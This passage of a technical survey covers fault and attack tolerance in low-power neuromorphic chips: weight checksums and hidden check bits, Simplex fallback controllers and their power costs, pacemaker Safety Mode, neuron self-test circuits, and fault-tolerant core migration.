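One top-bit flip changes $M$ by 128 and always changes $S_B$. Two flips that move $M$ in the same direction change it by 256, which changes $S_A$ but not $S_B$. Two flips that move $M$ in opposite directions cancel out. RADAR makes cancellation rarer by putting weights from distant parts of a layer into each group, so an attacker without the key can't easily choose a pair that cancels.

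RADAR detected about 9.6 of every 10 bit flips on ResNet-18. With groups of 512 weights, its check bits took up 5.6 KB and increased simulated running time by 1.8%. A CRC took up 36.4 KB and increased running time by about 10%. When RADAR finds a damaged group, it sets all the group's weights to zero, which brought accuracy back to 61%.

Zeroing worked less well on ResNet-20, a smaller network with about 260,000 weights. Its accuracy started at 90%. After ten flips and the repair, it was 81% with groups of eight weights but only 61% with groups of 32. Xylo Audio 3 has far fewer weights, so it would probably lose more accuracy, and setting an inhibitory weight to zero could make a neuron fire too often. Groups of eight would need 992 bytes of stored bits. A clean copy of the weights can be reloaded in about 25 milliseconds over a 10 Mbit/s link, so zeroing makes sense only as a stopgap.

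Li and colleagues were concerned with attacks on external memory chips and assumed that memory on the processor's own chip was safe. Milliwatt spiking chips usually keep their weights on the chip, where an attacker is more likely to use a debug port or a voltage glitch. An attacker who can rewrite whole weights can also change the lower bits, and RADAR's two stored bits detect those changes less reliably than changes to the top bit. Storing a third bit covers the second-highest position.

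#### Hiding the check bits inside the weights

SANAI, published in November 2026, needs no extra memory for its checks. For each group of 16 weights, its hardware version calculates 14 check bits from the top seven bits of every weight and stores them in the lowest bits of 14 of the weights. A secret sequence scrambles the check bits. The circuit detects any single bit flip as the weight is read from memory, but leaves the repair to software.

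Rahaman and colleagues synthesized the checker in 45 nm alongside an accelerator for conventional networks. It added 0.41% to the area and 0.63% to the dynamic power. Because the accelerator draws 113 milliwatts, that 0.63% is 0.7 milliwatts, more than Xylo Audio 2 draws in total. If the checker ran at Xylo's 6.25 MHz instead of 100 MHz and its power fell proportionally, it would still use about 50 microwatts whenever the network read weights continuously, while a scan every second needs 0.69 microwatts. Checking every load is therefore worthwhile only if even a few wrong inferences could do harm.

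Storing check data in the lowest bit of a weight changes the weight by up to one step. This barely affects a large image classifier, but the HyVox speaker-identification network has thresholds as low as 1, so one step could determine whether a neuron fires. Anyone adapting the method to a small spiking network would have to retest the network's accuracy.

A separate software part of SANAI corrects errors, and its key also decides which weights share a codeword. Attacks tend to concentrate on a few sensitive weights, so scattering those weights over many codewords keeps the number of errors in each codeword low. After 500 chosen bit flips, one classifier's accuracy fell to 10.1%, and the decoder restored it to 94.9%. Rahaman and colleagues describe the key as lightweight access control and do not claim a cryptographic guarantee.

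### When the chip changes its own weights

Whenever learning changes a weight, the hash of the whole memory changes and no longer matches the stored reference. Learning also lets an attacker alter weights without access to the memory. Sorrentino and colleagues describe spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a common learning rule in which a connection grows stronger if its input spike arrives before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it arrives afterwards. An attacker who controls the sounds reaching a microphone can influence that timing and so push the weights in a chosen direction. No check on the stored data can detect this, because the learning circuit makes every change correctly.

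SANAI's hidden check bits had no errors after ten epochs of gentle retraining because the retraining changed the weights too little to disturb them. Outdated references remain a problem on a chip that learns with whole-number weights. Changing such a weight moves it by at least one step, which flips its lowest bit, so the hardware version would have to recalculate its check bits after every update.

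The table compares other methods for a learning chip with the same 31,744 weights as Xylo Audio 3, which itself doesn't learn.

| Method | Extra storage | Work for each weight change | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash after each learning session | 32 bytes | None | Faults during learning |
| Incremental tag | 16 bytes and a key | Two Ascon calculations | Harmful learning |
| Running sum | 3 bytes | One addition | Changes that cancel out, harmful learning |
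| Bounds for each neuron | About 2 KB for 1,000 neurons | Two comparisons | Changes within the bounds |
| Good copy for rollback | 31,744 bytes | None | Repairs faults but doesn't detect them |

Hashing a snapshot suits a device that learns in short sessions. At the end of a session, the device locks the weights, hashes them and uses the hash as the reference until the next session begins. On the measured Ascon core, the hash uses up to about 1.3 microjoules per session, and each later scan uses the same amount. The method does not protect the weights during learning, and if a weight is already wrong when the session ends, the new hash includes the error.

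An incremental tag stays valid during learning. The device calculates a short keyed value $F_K(i, w_i)$ from each weight $w_i$ and its position $i$, and combines all of them with exclusive-or, an operation that cancels a value when applied twice. When a weight changes, the device removes the old value and adds the new one:

$$T' = T \oplus F_K(i, w_{old}) \oplus F_K(i, w_{new})$$

If a stray particle damages a weight and the learning circuit then updates it, the device removes the damaged value from the tag, even though the tag never included it. The tag therefore stays wrong, and the next full scan reveals the fault. Writing directly to the memory through a debug port also causes a mismatch, because the tag isn't updated. The tag must be in a protected register, or an attacker could restore an old tag together with the old weights.

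On the measured Ascon core, 12 rounds use roughly 150 to 310 picojoules, so each weight change uses 0.3 to 0.6 nanojoules. About 300 to 600 changes would use as much energy as the most energy-intensive learning step reported for ReckOn, 178 nanojoules. A newer manufacturing process would reduce the energy per change severalfold. Treating 16 neighbouring weights as one block also saves energy if the learning rule updates them together.

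A running sum needs much less circuitry. Whenever learning changes a weight, the circuit adds the difference between the new and old values to a 23-bit total, which takes a few hundred gate equivalents. A scan then recalculates the total from memory to check it. This would catch any single bit flip and most accidental combinations of flips. Subtracting a secret selection of the weights instead of adding them, as RADAR does, makes deliberate changes harder to hide, but an attacker who alters two weights by the same amount still has about an even chance of going undetected.

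Fixed limits on weight values do not need a reference that is updated as the weights change. In the RADAR experiments, 844 of the 1,000 attacked weights in ResNet-20 were between −32 and 32, and a top-bit flip moved each of them beyond −96 or 96. Limits of −95 and 95 would therefore have exposed at least 84% of the flips. These limits do not help a network that uses the full range of weights, and an attacker can gradually change what the network does while keeping every weight within its limits. Limiting how far the weights may move in one session slows this kind of attack.

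Only restoring a good copy of the weights can undo harmful learning. At the memory density of Trikarenos, a second copy on the chip would take roughly 0.05 mm², or 12% of ReckOn's core area. A copy in external flash takes no area on the chip, but it needs an authentication tag and a version number, and repeated writing wears flash out.

The device also needs evidence that a new copy is good before replacing the previous one. It can run the network on stored examples with known answers, but this takes far more energy than calculating a hash. Ten HyVox test windows use 16 millijoules of dynamic energy, over 10,000 times as much as one scan. Testing once a day would average 0.19 microwatts, which fits the power budget, but once a minute would average 272 microwatts.

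Ten examples can still be too few to detect a slow decline, and the device might then save a slightly worse copy every day. Keeping the factory weights in read-only memory lets the device restore them, but doing so erases everything it has learned about its wearer.

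## Fallback controllers

A fallback controller is a program or circuit, simpler than the neural network, that keeps the device safe while the network is faulty or unfit. It is easy enough to test thoroughly and can take over at once, whereas restoring good weights would take too long if a robot were already steering towards a wall. The power it adds depends mostly on whether it is off, asleep or running while the network works.

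### The Simplex design

Most fallback controllers follow the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Sha explains the idea with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They can still use the fast program if a small proven routine restricts it to rearranging the list and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program sorts the list.

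A robot's commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to know the correct steering angle at a given moment. Simplex therefore checks the consequences of a command. A decision module predicts the state the robot would reach, and allows the command only if the simple controller could recover from there. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight software should keep the aircraft within limits that an older, simpler controller based on the 747 can handle.

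The simple controller may do very little. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it typically halts the system or applies classical control methods.

One argument for a simple fallback over several equal copies comes from lecture slides based on Sha's, University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*. They model the probability that a program runs without failure for a time $t$ as

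$$R = e^{-kCt/E}$$

where $C$ is the program's complexity, $E$ is the effort spent on making it reliable, and $k$ is a constant. Three versions with a majority vote have to share the effort, so each gets a third of it. The table applies the formula to the slides' example, a program that runs for ten years on average before it fails. The last row splits the effort equally between the program and its fallback.

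| Design, same total effort | Still safe after 1 year | Still safe after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 90.5% | 22.3% |
| Three versions with a vote | 83.3% | 0.04% |
| One program and a fallback a tenth as complex | 99.6% | 75.4% |

The formula is an assumption about software, not a measurement. The last row also assumes that the decision module never fails and that no single fault stops both controllers.

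### How much time a takeover has

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as those from which the simple controller can keep the device safe from then on. Engineers calculate this region in advance, often as an ellipsoid:

$$x^T P x \le c$$

Here $x$ lists the state variables, the matrix $P$ sets the ellipsoid's shape and $c$ sets its size. For a robot with two state variables (distance from the path and heading error), the device stores four numbers and needs about a dozen arithmetic operations per check.

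The switch has to happen before the state reaches the edge of the region, because the device keeps moving under the faulty command until the fallback acts:

$$t_{detect} + t_{wake} + t_{control} \le t_{left}$$

The time to detect the fault, the time to start the fallback, and one control period (the interval between commands) must together fit within the time before the faulty device leaves the region. A robot that is 20 centimetres from the edge and drifting towards it at half a metre per second has 400 milliseconds. If it sends a command every 50 milliseconds, detection and start-up must fit into the remaining 350.

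Missing this deadline can cause the system to fail even if the fault goes away. In *Calculation of Critical Fault Recovery Time for Nonlinear Systems* (2014), Tabatabaeipour and Blanke simulated a generator with a short circuit on its line. The fault lasted 0.48 time units. By then the generator had left the recoverable region, so it fell out of step with the grid even though the line was working again.

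A common way to allow for the delay is to shrink the region by the distance the state could move in one time step. A slow wake-up shrinks it further. If a robot can drift at one metre per second, every extra 100 milliseconds of wake-up time removes another 10 centimetres from the space where the neural network may steer.

Errors in the robot's model can take up far more of the margin than a wake-up does. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on a delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. In idealized simulations with reversed steering, predicting one 50-millisecond period ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. With the same setting, injected faults carried the real robot 5 to 11 metres off the path. Predicting ten periods ahead still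 allowed three violations, and only fifteen periods, or 750 milliseconds, kept every configuration within the limit.

The model used to calculate the region left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. The prediction already had to look 750 milliseconds ahead to compensate, so a millisecond of wake-up time would have made little difference. A broken wheel would be worse because it changes how the robot moves, which invalidates a region calculated for an undamaged robot.

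Jäger and colleagues also let a neural network trained to copy a human driver control the robot, and they predicted twelve periods ahead. In three runs, the robot strayed at most 41 centimetres. The fallback controller took over about once per run, for just over a second at most.

The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst on a processor rated at 35 watts. If a small microcontroller took fifty times as long, the average check would take 1.4 milliseconds and the slowest about 200, or four control periods. The team's method looks up the state in a map of several hundred small cells, which together cover more of the true region than an ellipsoid does. A milliwatt device would probably have to use the smaller ellipsoid to keep the check short and predictable.

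A sensor that only classifies sounds or brain signals doesn't control anything, so it has no such region. Its deadline is the fault-tolerant time interval described earlier. A monitor has to detect when the network is unfit.

### Switched off, asleep or running

Simplex designs usually keep the fallback running. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a backup that continuously computes a safe response. In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), both controllers receive all the sensor data they need and calculate their own outputs. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the safety guarantee depends on both the fallback and the decision module running in every control cycle.

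A processor can run in every control cycle and sleep in between. The table compares the options for a microcontroller that uses 0.05 milliwatts asleep and about 13.3 milliwatts running, figures that Addy and colleagues measured for an ordinary low-power model at 50 MHz. The comparison assumes that the microcontroller takes 200 milliseconds to start from off and one millisecond to wake from sleep, and that the control period is 50 milliseconds. A fallback that has not been reading the sensors also needs a second reading, one period after the first, to work out how fast the device is moving.

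| Standby | Average power | Takeover delay after detection |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Near zero | Up to 300 ms |
| Asleep | 0.05 mW | Up to 101 ms |
| Awake for 1 ms in every period | 0.32 mW | Up to 50 ms |
| Running constantly | 13.3 mW | Up to 50 ms |

A fallback controller that wakes in every control period has the same takeover delay as one that runs constantly, but uses about a fortieth of the power. Running it constantly makes sense only if it has enough to calculate to fill the whole period.

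A fallback that is switched off uses the least power, but it could break without anyone noticing. Starting it once a day for a 300-millisecond test takes about 4 millijoules, an average of less than 0.05 microwatts. The decision module has to run in every cycle, so if it shares a microcontroller with the fallback, that microcontroller can't stay off or asleep.

For other patterns of use, the average power is

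$$P_{avg} = P_{sleep} + d\,(P_{run} - P_{sleep})$$

where $d$ is the fraction of time the processor is awake. At 1% this gives 0.18 milliwatts. The next table compares the results with the 507 microwatts that Xylo Audio 2 drew while recognizing keywords.

| Time awake | Average power | Relative to Xylo Audio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 mW | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.06 mW | 12% |
| 1% | 0.18 mW | 36% |
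| 10% | 1.4 mW | 2.7 times |
| Constantly | 13.3 mW | 26 times |

If the fallback microcontroller ran constantly, it would draw more than three times as much power as Xylo Audio 3 and its host combined. Even if it ran only 1% of the time, it could use more power than the neuromorphic chip does during quiet periods, when a Xylo processor draws less than 0.1 milliwatts. Adding the microcontroller to POLYN's 34-microwatt voice detector would more than double the total power, even if the microcontroller stayed asleep.

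The microcontroller's relative overhead is smaller when each inference takes more energy. *Neuromorphic Energy-Aware Learning for Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation* reports 164 microjoules per inference for a controller on Xylo that adjusts electrical brain stimulation. Waking the microcontroller for one millisecond after each inference would add 13.3 microjoules, or 8%, not counting the power it draws while asleep.

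A more efficient processor reduces power more than a better wake schedule does. Bauer and colleagues measured 4.8 microwatts per megahertz for their 22 nm microcontroller, so running it constantly at 50 MHz takes 0.24 milliwatts. The ordinary microcontroller averages close to that when it is awake 1% of the time.

A fixed circuit could work without a processor. By a rough count, a 16-bit multiplier with the registers and control logic for a two-variable ellipsoid check takes about 3,000 gate equivalents. At the density assumed earlier for a 28 nm process, that is 0.0015 mm², or 0.3% of ReckOn's core. Such a circuit could monitor a small robot every cycle and stop its motors, but it couldn't steer the robot home, and engineers couldn't easily correct it after manufacture.

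### Using a processor that is already there

Many neuromorphic devices already contain a processor that could run the fallback. In HyVox, the host takes 0.16 milliseconds to compare voices after each three-second window. Adding a one-millisecond fallback task to every window would use about 4.4 microwatts, based on the 13.3-milliwatt figure, or 0.2% of the idle power of the chip and its host. A separate microcontroller for the same task would add about 54 microwatts, nearly all of it in sleep mode.

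Pulsar's RISC-V core could also run the fallback controller. This would take some memory and processing time but no new silicon. An 8 KB program would fill about 2% of the chip's 384 KB of memory. The extra energy would be small if the core were already awake to handle the network's results.

This saving makes the two controllers less independent. If both use one clock, they both freeze when the oscillator stops. A dip in a shared supply can reset them together, and a bug in the code that manages the network can overwrite the fallback's program in shared memory. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* describes how an operating-system fault can crash the fallback or the decision module, leaving the physical system unprotected.

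Even a rare fault that disables both the network and its fallback can matter more than all their separate faults. Suppose the network has a 1% chance of failing in a given year and the fallback a 0.1% chance. If the failures are independent, both fail in about one device in 100,000. If the two also share a power supply that fails in one device in 1,000, the chance of losing both rises about a hundredfold, and making the fallback program more reliable barely reduces it.

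Sha requires designers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, and suggests building the simple controller into a programmable chip, where an operating-system fault can't reach it. *S3A* (2012) describes putting the decision module on such a chip too. The Boeing 777 goes much further, with three parallel control channels that each use processors from three different manufacturers, according to *Using simplicity to control complexity*.

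A milliwatt device can't support nine processors, but some separation takes little power. Read-only memory protects the fallback's program from stray writes. An external watchdog with its own clock, such as the TPL5010, which draws under 0.1 microwatts, can detect that the shared processor has stopped and trigger a circuit that cuts the motors. This is enough for a robot that is safe when it stands still. A device that has to keep acting, such as a heart or brain stimulator, needs a second controller that can run after the shared processor fails.

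### Safety Mode in pacemakers

Implanted pacemakers have such a second mode, and their power budget is similar to that of the smallest neuromorphic chips. A one-amp-hour, 2.8-volt battery that lasts ten years can supply an average of 32 microwatts for the whole device. Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers can enter Safety Mode, which The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Boston Scientific pacemakers linked to two deaths subject of FDA safety alert* (2024) describes as non-programmable backup pacing. Three power-on resets within 48 hours trigger this mode, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*.

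Safety Mode itself endangered some patients. FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024), a notice from the US medical regulator, reported that a manufacturing problem in some batteries could leave the system short of power and put it into Safety Mode permanently. The limited pacing in this mode did not always regulate the patient's heart properly, and surgeons had to replace the pacemaker. The current notice, FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*, links the switch to radio communication in devices whose batteries had developed high internal resistance. By 18 March 2026, Boston Scientific had reported four deaths and 2,557 serious injuries associated with the issue.

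When a battery's internal resistance is high, drawing current lowers the voltage that reaches the electronics. The pacemaker's normal and backup modes use the same battery, and counting resets doesn't show whether the processor is broken or the voltage dropped briefly. Unlike Simplex, Safety Mode also doesn't return control when conditions improve. A permanent switch is reasonable after a lasting hardware fault, but here a temporary load could trigger it.

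Boston Scientific's repair, released in August 2025, mainly reduced the load on the battery. The software turns off one type of wireless communication when the battery's resistance reaches a threshold. The first version missed some radio wake-ups and could misread the battery test near a magnet, so the company corrected both problems in March 2026. The FDA notice says a related battery warning may be too sensitive, which could lead surgeons to remove pacemakers too early. Neither notice gives the power or area of the backup pacing circuit.

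A sleeping fallback controller could fail as it wakes if the device runs on a worn coin cell. Waking a 13.3-milliwatt processor draws about 4.4 milliamps at 3 volts. If the cell has an internal resistance of 100 ohms, that current lowers its voltage by more than 0.4 volts, possibly enough to reset the device as the fallback starts. Pulsar typically draws 0.5 milliwatts, which would lower the voltage by less than 0.02 volts. A capacitor of about 45 microfarads could supply a one-millisecond wake-up with a drop of only 0.1 volts, but a fallback that runs for minutes still depends on the battery.

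### A protected processor beside Akida

Frontgrade Gaisler's *Product Brief GR801* (2026) describes the GR801, a 28 nm chip for spacecraft that combines BrainChip's Akida neuromorphic accelerator with a conventional processor, a fault-tolerant RISC-V core called NOEL-V. Error correction covers NOEL-V, the 8 MB of on-chip memory and all the buffers. Akida's memories have only fault detection, so the customer's software must handle the faults.

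This division would suit Simplex, with the protected core as the trusted controller. However, Frontgrade Gaisler assigns the core to system management and configuration, and doesn't describe it as a fallback. Customers would have to write the simple controller and the decision rule themselves. Both processors would also stop if the chip's power supply failed.

Detecting errors takes much less memory than correcting them. One parity bit for every 32-bit word would add 0.1 MB to Akida's private 3.2 MB, compared with 0.7 MB for the error-correcting code described earlier. Frontgrade Gaisler doesn't say which method it uses. It also gives no power consumption or die area in the brief or on its product page, *GR801*, which still lists the chip as in development. The GR801 is unlikely to be a milliwatt device because it includes PCI Express and gigabit Ethernet.

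Parity can't repair a damaged weight, so the software would have to load a clean copy. Reloading all 3.2 MB over one of the chip's 200 Mbit/s links would take at least 128 milliseconds. If the spacecraft were steering by the network's output, the RISC-V core would have to take over steering during the reload.

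## Self-test and repair inside the spiking array

Loading clean weights doesn't help if the circuit that uses them is permanently broken. Experiments support the common view that a spiking network can keep working when neurons fall silent, but a single neuron that never stops firing can ruin the network's output, so this tolerance doesn't remove the need for repair circuits on small chips. The view is based on the brain, which loses neurons every day and keeps working. Theilman and Aimone (2026), in *Intrinsic Numerical Robustness and Fault Tolerance in a Neuromorphic Algorithm*, note that researchers have long speculated about such tolerance without demonstrating it in applications.

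### Tolerance from redundancy

Theilman and Aimone tested a spiking algorithm that solves equations from physics. It covers a surface with a grid of points and uses a group of neurons to represent the value at each point. They disabled random neurons before each run, and with 16 neurons per point, accuracy held until about 32% of the neurons were disabled. When they instead deleted random spikes at every time step, the error stayed within a factor of ten of its normal level until about 90% of the spikes were deleted.

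When some neurons in a group stop firing, the others fire faster to compensate, until they would have to fire more than once per time step. This tolerance requires the chip to store and power 16 neurons for every value. Theilman and Aimone also say that the robustness of spiking networks for artificial intelligence remains an open question.

One spiking image classifier on an FPGA tolerated less, but its accuracy fell gradually. *Hardware-Software Co-Design for Event-Driven SNN Deployment on Low-Cost Neuromorphic FPGAs* (2026) reports accuracy of 87.40% with all input spikes present, 86.31% with a quarter missing, 82.38% with half missing and 69.74% with three-quarters missing. Missing spikes are a mild fault because they only weaken the input, whereas a broken neuron can also add false spikes.

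### Dead, saturated and mistimed neurons

Researchers study such faults by deliberately breaking part of a simulated network and measuring how much accuracy it loses, a method called fault injection. Spyrou, El-Sayed and colleagues did this in *Neuron Fault Tolerance in Spiking Neural Networks* (2021) with two networks that process recordings from an event camera. One recognises handwritten digits and the other recognises 11 hand and arm gestures. The team broke one neuron at a time, making it dead (it never fires), saturated (it fires at every time step, even without input) or mistimed (it fires at the wrong moments or the wrong rate).

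In their model, a spike that arrives over a connection of weight $w$ changes the membrane potential by $w\,\varepsilon(t)$, where

$$\varepsilon(t) = \frac{t}{\tau_s}\,e^{\,1 - t/\tau_s}$$

and $t$ is the time since the spike. The effect peaks at $t = \tau_s$ and then fades. To mistime a neuron, the team changed $\tau_s$. If it is much too short, each spike's effect fades before the next one arrives, and the neuron may never fire. If it is much too long, the effects pile up and the neuron fires too easily. Severe timing faults therefore resemble dead or saturated neurons.

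Dead and mistimed neurons reduced accuracy only in the output layer and the hidden layer just before it, while saturated neurons could reduce it in any layer. Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos (2024), in *SpikeFI*, later measured the difference in the output layer of a similar digit network, which is normally 97.8% accurate. A dead output neuron lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average, and a saturated one lowered it to about 10%. A dead neuron makes the network miss one of the ten digits, while a saturated neuron makes it choose the same digit every time, so it is right only when that digit is the correct answer.

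Weight faults follow the same pattern. In the *SpikeFI* experiments, weights stuck at zero or at a large negative value seldom mattered, but those stuck at a large positive value could make the next neuron fire almost constantly. *On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems* (Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that convolutional layers withstand neuron faults better than fully connected ones. That is a bad sign for a chip like Xylo, whose hidden neurons connect directly to one another, because a saturated neuron's extra spikes could keep circulating.

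### Dropout as free protection

Dropout is a training method that temporarily removes random neurons at each step, so the network can't depend on any one of them. During training, Spyrou and colleagues dropped half the neurons in the last hidden layer of both networks, and 10 to 20% in the earlier layers of the digit network. Afterwards, a dead neuron in a hidden layer made almost no difference, and the same was true of a mistimed neuron in the last hidden layer for values of $\tau_s$ from 1% to 300% of normal.

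| Fault | Hidden layers, ordinary training | Hidden layers, with dropout | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | Harmful in the last one | Almost harmless | One class lost |
| Mistimed | Harmful in the last one if severe | Almost harmless | Harmful if severe |
| Saturated | Can be harmful in any | Still harmful, sometimes more so | One class always wins |

Dropout needs no extra circuits, and it raised the gesture network's fault-free accuracy from 82.2% to 87.88%. The digit network lost no accuracy with up to 40% of the neurons in its last hidden layer dead. The gesture network stayed above 80% accuracy with 102 of the 512 neurons in its last hidden layer dead.

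However, a network can tolerate losing neurons only if it has spare ones. The gesture network's last hidden layer alone would use half of Xylo Audio 3's 1,000 hidden neurons. Heavy pruning, like that needed to fit HyVox onto the chip, also removes the redundancy that dropout relies on. Dropout is still worth using on a small network because it adds no power or area to the chip, but the designer has to repeat the fault injection after pruning.

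### Detecting a saturated neuron and switching it off

With dropout in place, the hidden layers need circuits only against saturation. Spyrou and colleagues designed two self-tests to detect it. The offline test runs while the network is idle. A multiplexer, a switch between two inputs, replaces each neuron's usual input with a short test pulse. After a delay, an AND gate passes the neuron's output to a latch, which stores one bit. By then a healthy neuron has stopped firing, so only a saturated one sets the latch. The test is quick because it runs on all the neurons at once.

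The online test runs during normal operation. A three-bit counter counts the neuron's output spikes and resets to zero whenever an input spike arrives. A healthy neuron in these networks needs several input spikes before it fires once, so its counter stays low. A saturated neuron keeps firing without input, so its counter overflows at eight and sets a latch.

The latch then switches the neuron off through a single extra transistor. This turns the saturated neuron into a dead one, a change Spyrou and colleagues call "fault hopping". The neuron stops drawing power, and a network trained with dropout can tolerate its loss. Alternatively, the circuit that delivers spikes can set all the neuron's outgoing weights to zero. One such circuit serves the whole array, but the faulty neuron keeps firing and using energy.

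The paper lists the parts but gives no percentage for area or power. By a rough count, the offline test takes about 10 gate equivalents (GE) per neuron and the online test about 50, or about 2% and 9% of the 540-GE neuron that Duran and colleagues built. The offline circuits use almost no energy between tests, while the online counter switches every time the neuron fires.

The online test would need changes to work on Xylo. A healthy Xylo neuron can send up to 31 spikes in one time step, which would overflow a three-bit counter and make the neuron look faulty. The test could also miss a saturated neuron that receives input at nearly every step, because its counter would keep returning to zero before reaching eight. The offline test avoids both problems, provided the device has idle periods in which to run it.

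Many small digital chips, including the research processor ODIN, keep neuron state in memory and use one circuit to update all the neurons in turn. A stuck gate in that circuit can affect every neuron at once, and dropout does not help. A per-neuron switch is therefore most useful on analog arrays, where each neuron has its own transistors.

Spyrou and colleagues triplicate the output neurons and add a four-gate voter. Output neurons make up 0.57% of the digit network and 0.04% of the gesture network, so the copies add about 1% and 0.1% more neurons. The increase would be larger on a small chip like ReckOn, where tripling all 16 output neurons would add 32 neurons, or 12%. A two-class detector would need only six output neurons after tripling, so it could use the existing 16. If the three copies shared an update circuit, the vote would catch errors in their separate weights and states but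 not a fault in that circuit.

### One test circuit for many neurons

Sharing one tester among many neurons takes less area than building one into each neuron. *Self-Testing Analog Spiking Neuron Circuit* (El-Sayed, Camuñas-Mesa and colleagues, 2019) describes a shared tester for an analog neuron that can fire in four patterns, such as steady spikes or bursts. A generator slowly varies two control voltages so that a healthy neuron produces all four patterns in turn, and a small digital block signals a fault if any pattern is missing. The test takes about 30 microseconds per neuron in simulation, so testing 1,000 neurons one after another would take about 30 milliseconds.

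The tester detected 90.6% of the defects that the team injected. It also failed about 30% of neurons that had no injected defect, only the normal variation of a 0.35-micrometre manufacturing process. Switching off every neuron that failed the test could remove more neurons than the gesture network can tolerate losing. A neuron that can't produce bursts may still be usable in a network that needs only steady spikes, so the test should cover only the patterns the network uses.

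Testing fewer neurons is another way to save time. In *Efficient Built-In Self-Test Strategy for Neuromorphic Hardware Based On Alarm Placement*, Mustafazade, Das and Kandasamy (2024) use the fact that a faulty neuron also disturbs the neurons it feeds. They apply a test pattern and compare the spikes of a few chosen neurons, called alarms, with the expected spikes. Two alarms can distinguish faults in three neurons if one neuron's faults reach only the first alarm, another's reach only the second, and the third's reach both. In principle, ten alarms could distinguish faults in 1,023 neurons, though real connections rarely form the pattern this requires. The abstract gives no figures for area or power.

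Conventional accelerators offer more exact figures. Peltekis, Nicopoulos and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Periodic Online Testing for Sparse Systolic Tensor Arrays*, test an array of multipliers each time it loads new weights. They first set every input to 1, so that each column adds up its own weights, and compare the sum $V$ with a stored value. They then set every input to −1 and start the sum at −1, which gives

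$$-V - 1 = \overline{V}$$

where $\overline{V}$ is $V$ with every bit inverted. Each output bit has now been both 0 and 1, so a bit stuck at either value causes an error in one of the two tests. Two more tests check the circuits that select and pass on the inputs.

The four tests take four clock cycles. In a design synthesized in 28 nm, they added 3% to the array's area and 0.5 to 2% to running time, and they covered about 94% of possible stuck-at faults. The method can identify the faulty column but doesn't repair it.

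A spiking array could use the first test. If every connection carries one spike, each neuron's synaptic current rises by the sum of its weights, which the chip can compare with a stored sum. Storing 16-bit sums for 1,000 neurons would take 2 KB. Reading all of Xylo Audio 3's recurrent weights would take 0.08 microjoules, the same as in a tag scan and about 1% of the energy of an inference on Xylo Audio 2. The test would check the weights and the adder together, but not the leak, the threshold or the reset.

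### Working around damaged weights and neurons

Once a test has located the faults, the chip can retrain its network around them. In the *SpikeFI* experiments, a network trained with up to 100 faults still reached its normal accuracy. But retraining requires the training data and takes the device out of service. *RescueSNN* (Putra, Hanif and Shafique, 2023) instead rearranges the existing weights so that the faults do less harm.

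The design is a grid of 256 by 256 eight-bit weights, with one neuron circuit per column. If some of a weight's cells are stuck, the chip rotates the weight's bits so that the least important ones land in the damaged cells. A shifter restores the order when the network reads the weight. The mapping allows at most two faulty bits per weight.

RescueSNN considers four neuron faults: a membrane potential that can't rise, can't leak or can't reset, and a neuron that can't send spikes. Only the failed reset did serious damage, because it makes the neuron fire continuously. One version of the method avoids every column with a faulty neuron, which could cut throughput by 30% when a tenth of the possible fault locations were faulty. A more selective version avoids only columns with failed resets. It kept the throughput loss below 25% even when half of the locations were faulty, and accuracy on handwritten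 digits improved by up to 80% compared with the unprotected chip.

Synthesized in a 65 nm process, the original engine occupies 6.27 mm² and the protected one 8.56 mm², an increase of 36.5%. The control unit, whose registers store a three-bit rotation for each weight, accounts for 36.2 percentage points of that increase, and the shifters that move the bits account for the other 0.3. Energy rose by at most 30%.

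Storing three rotation bits for every eight-bit weight takes a lot of memory for a chip with few faults. A list of only the damaged weights in Xylo Audio 3 would need about 18 bits per weight, 15 for the address and three for the rotation, so it would be smaller than a full table unless more than a sixth of the weights were damaged. If one cell in 10,000 were bad, the list would hold about 25 weights and fit in 60 bytes. Checking the list on each read would take some energy, but the list would need far less silicon than the full table.

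ECC is also smaller than the full table. ECC requires no fault map and needs seven extra bits for every four weights, compared with twelve for RescueSNN. RescueSNN becomes attractive only when several cells in the same word are bad, which is more likely in a chip that runs at a very low voltage or is near the end of its life.

### Moving the work of a failed core

On chips with many cores, a healthy core can take over from a broken one. The usual method copies the broken core's weights and neuron state to another core, which must have enough free memory. *Migrate Computation, Not Data* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes SpikeRelay, which leaves the data in the broken core. A rescue core reads the data over the chip's network, updates the neurons and writes the results back, while the broken core continues to pass on spikes.

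In simulations of a chip modelled on Intel's Loihi, with 1,024 cores and 768 KB of memory per core, SpikeRelay recovered from core failures in 3 to 97 clock cycles on real workloads. Methods that copy data take 10,000 to 1,000,000 cycles. The rescue core needs a buffer of only 4 bytes per neuron. With 92.2% of the memory in use and half the cores broken, SpikeRelay kept every affected neuron running, while the best alternative saved 22.1% of them.

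At the same 50% fault rate, the busiest core did about 27% more work. Cao and colleagues call this a lower bound because they assume that messages never delay one another. They also assume that another circuit has already diagnosed the fault and that the broken core's memory and router still work. They didn't measure area or power, and the simulated chip has over 6,000 times as much memory as Xylo.

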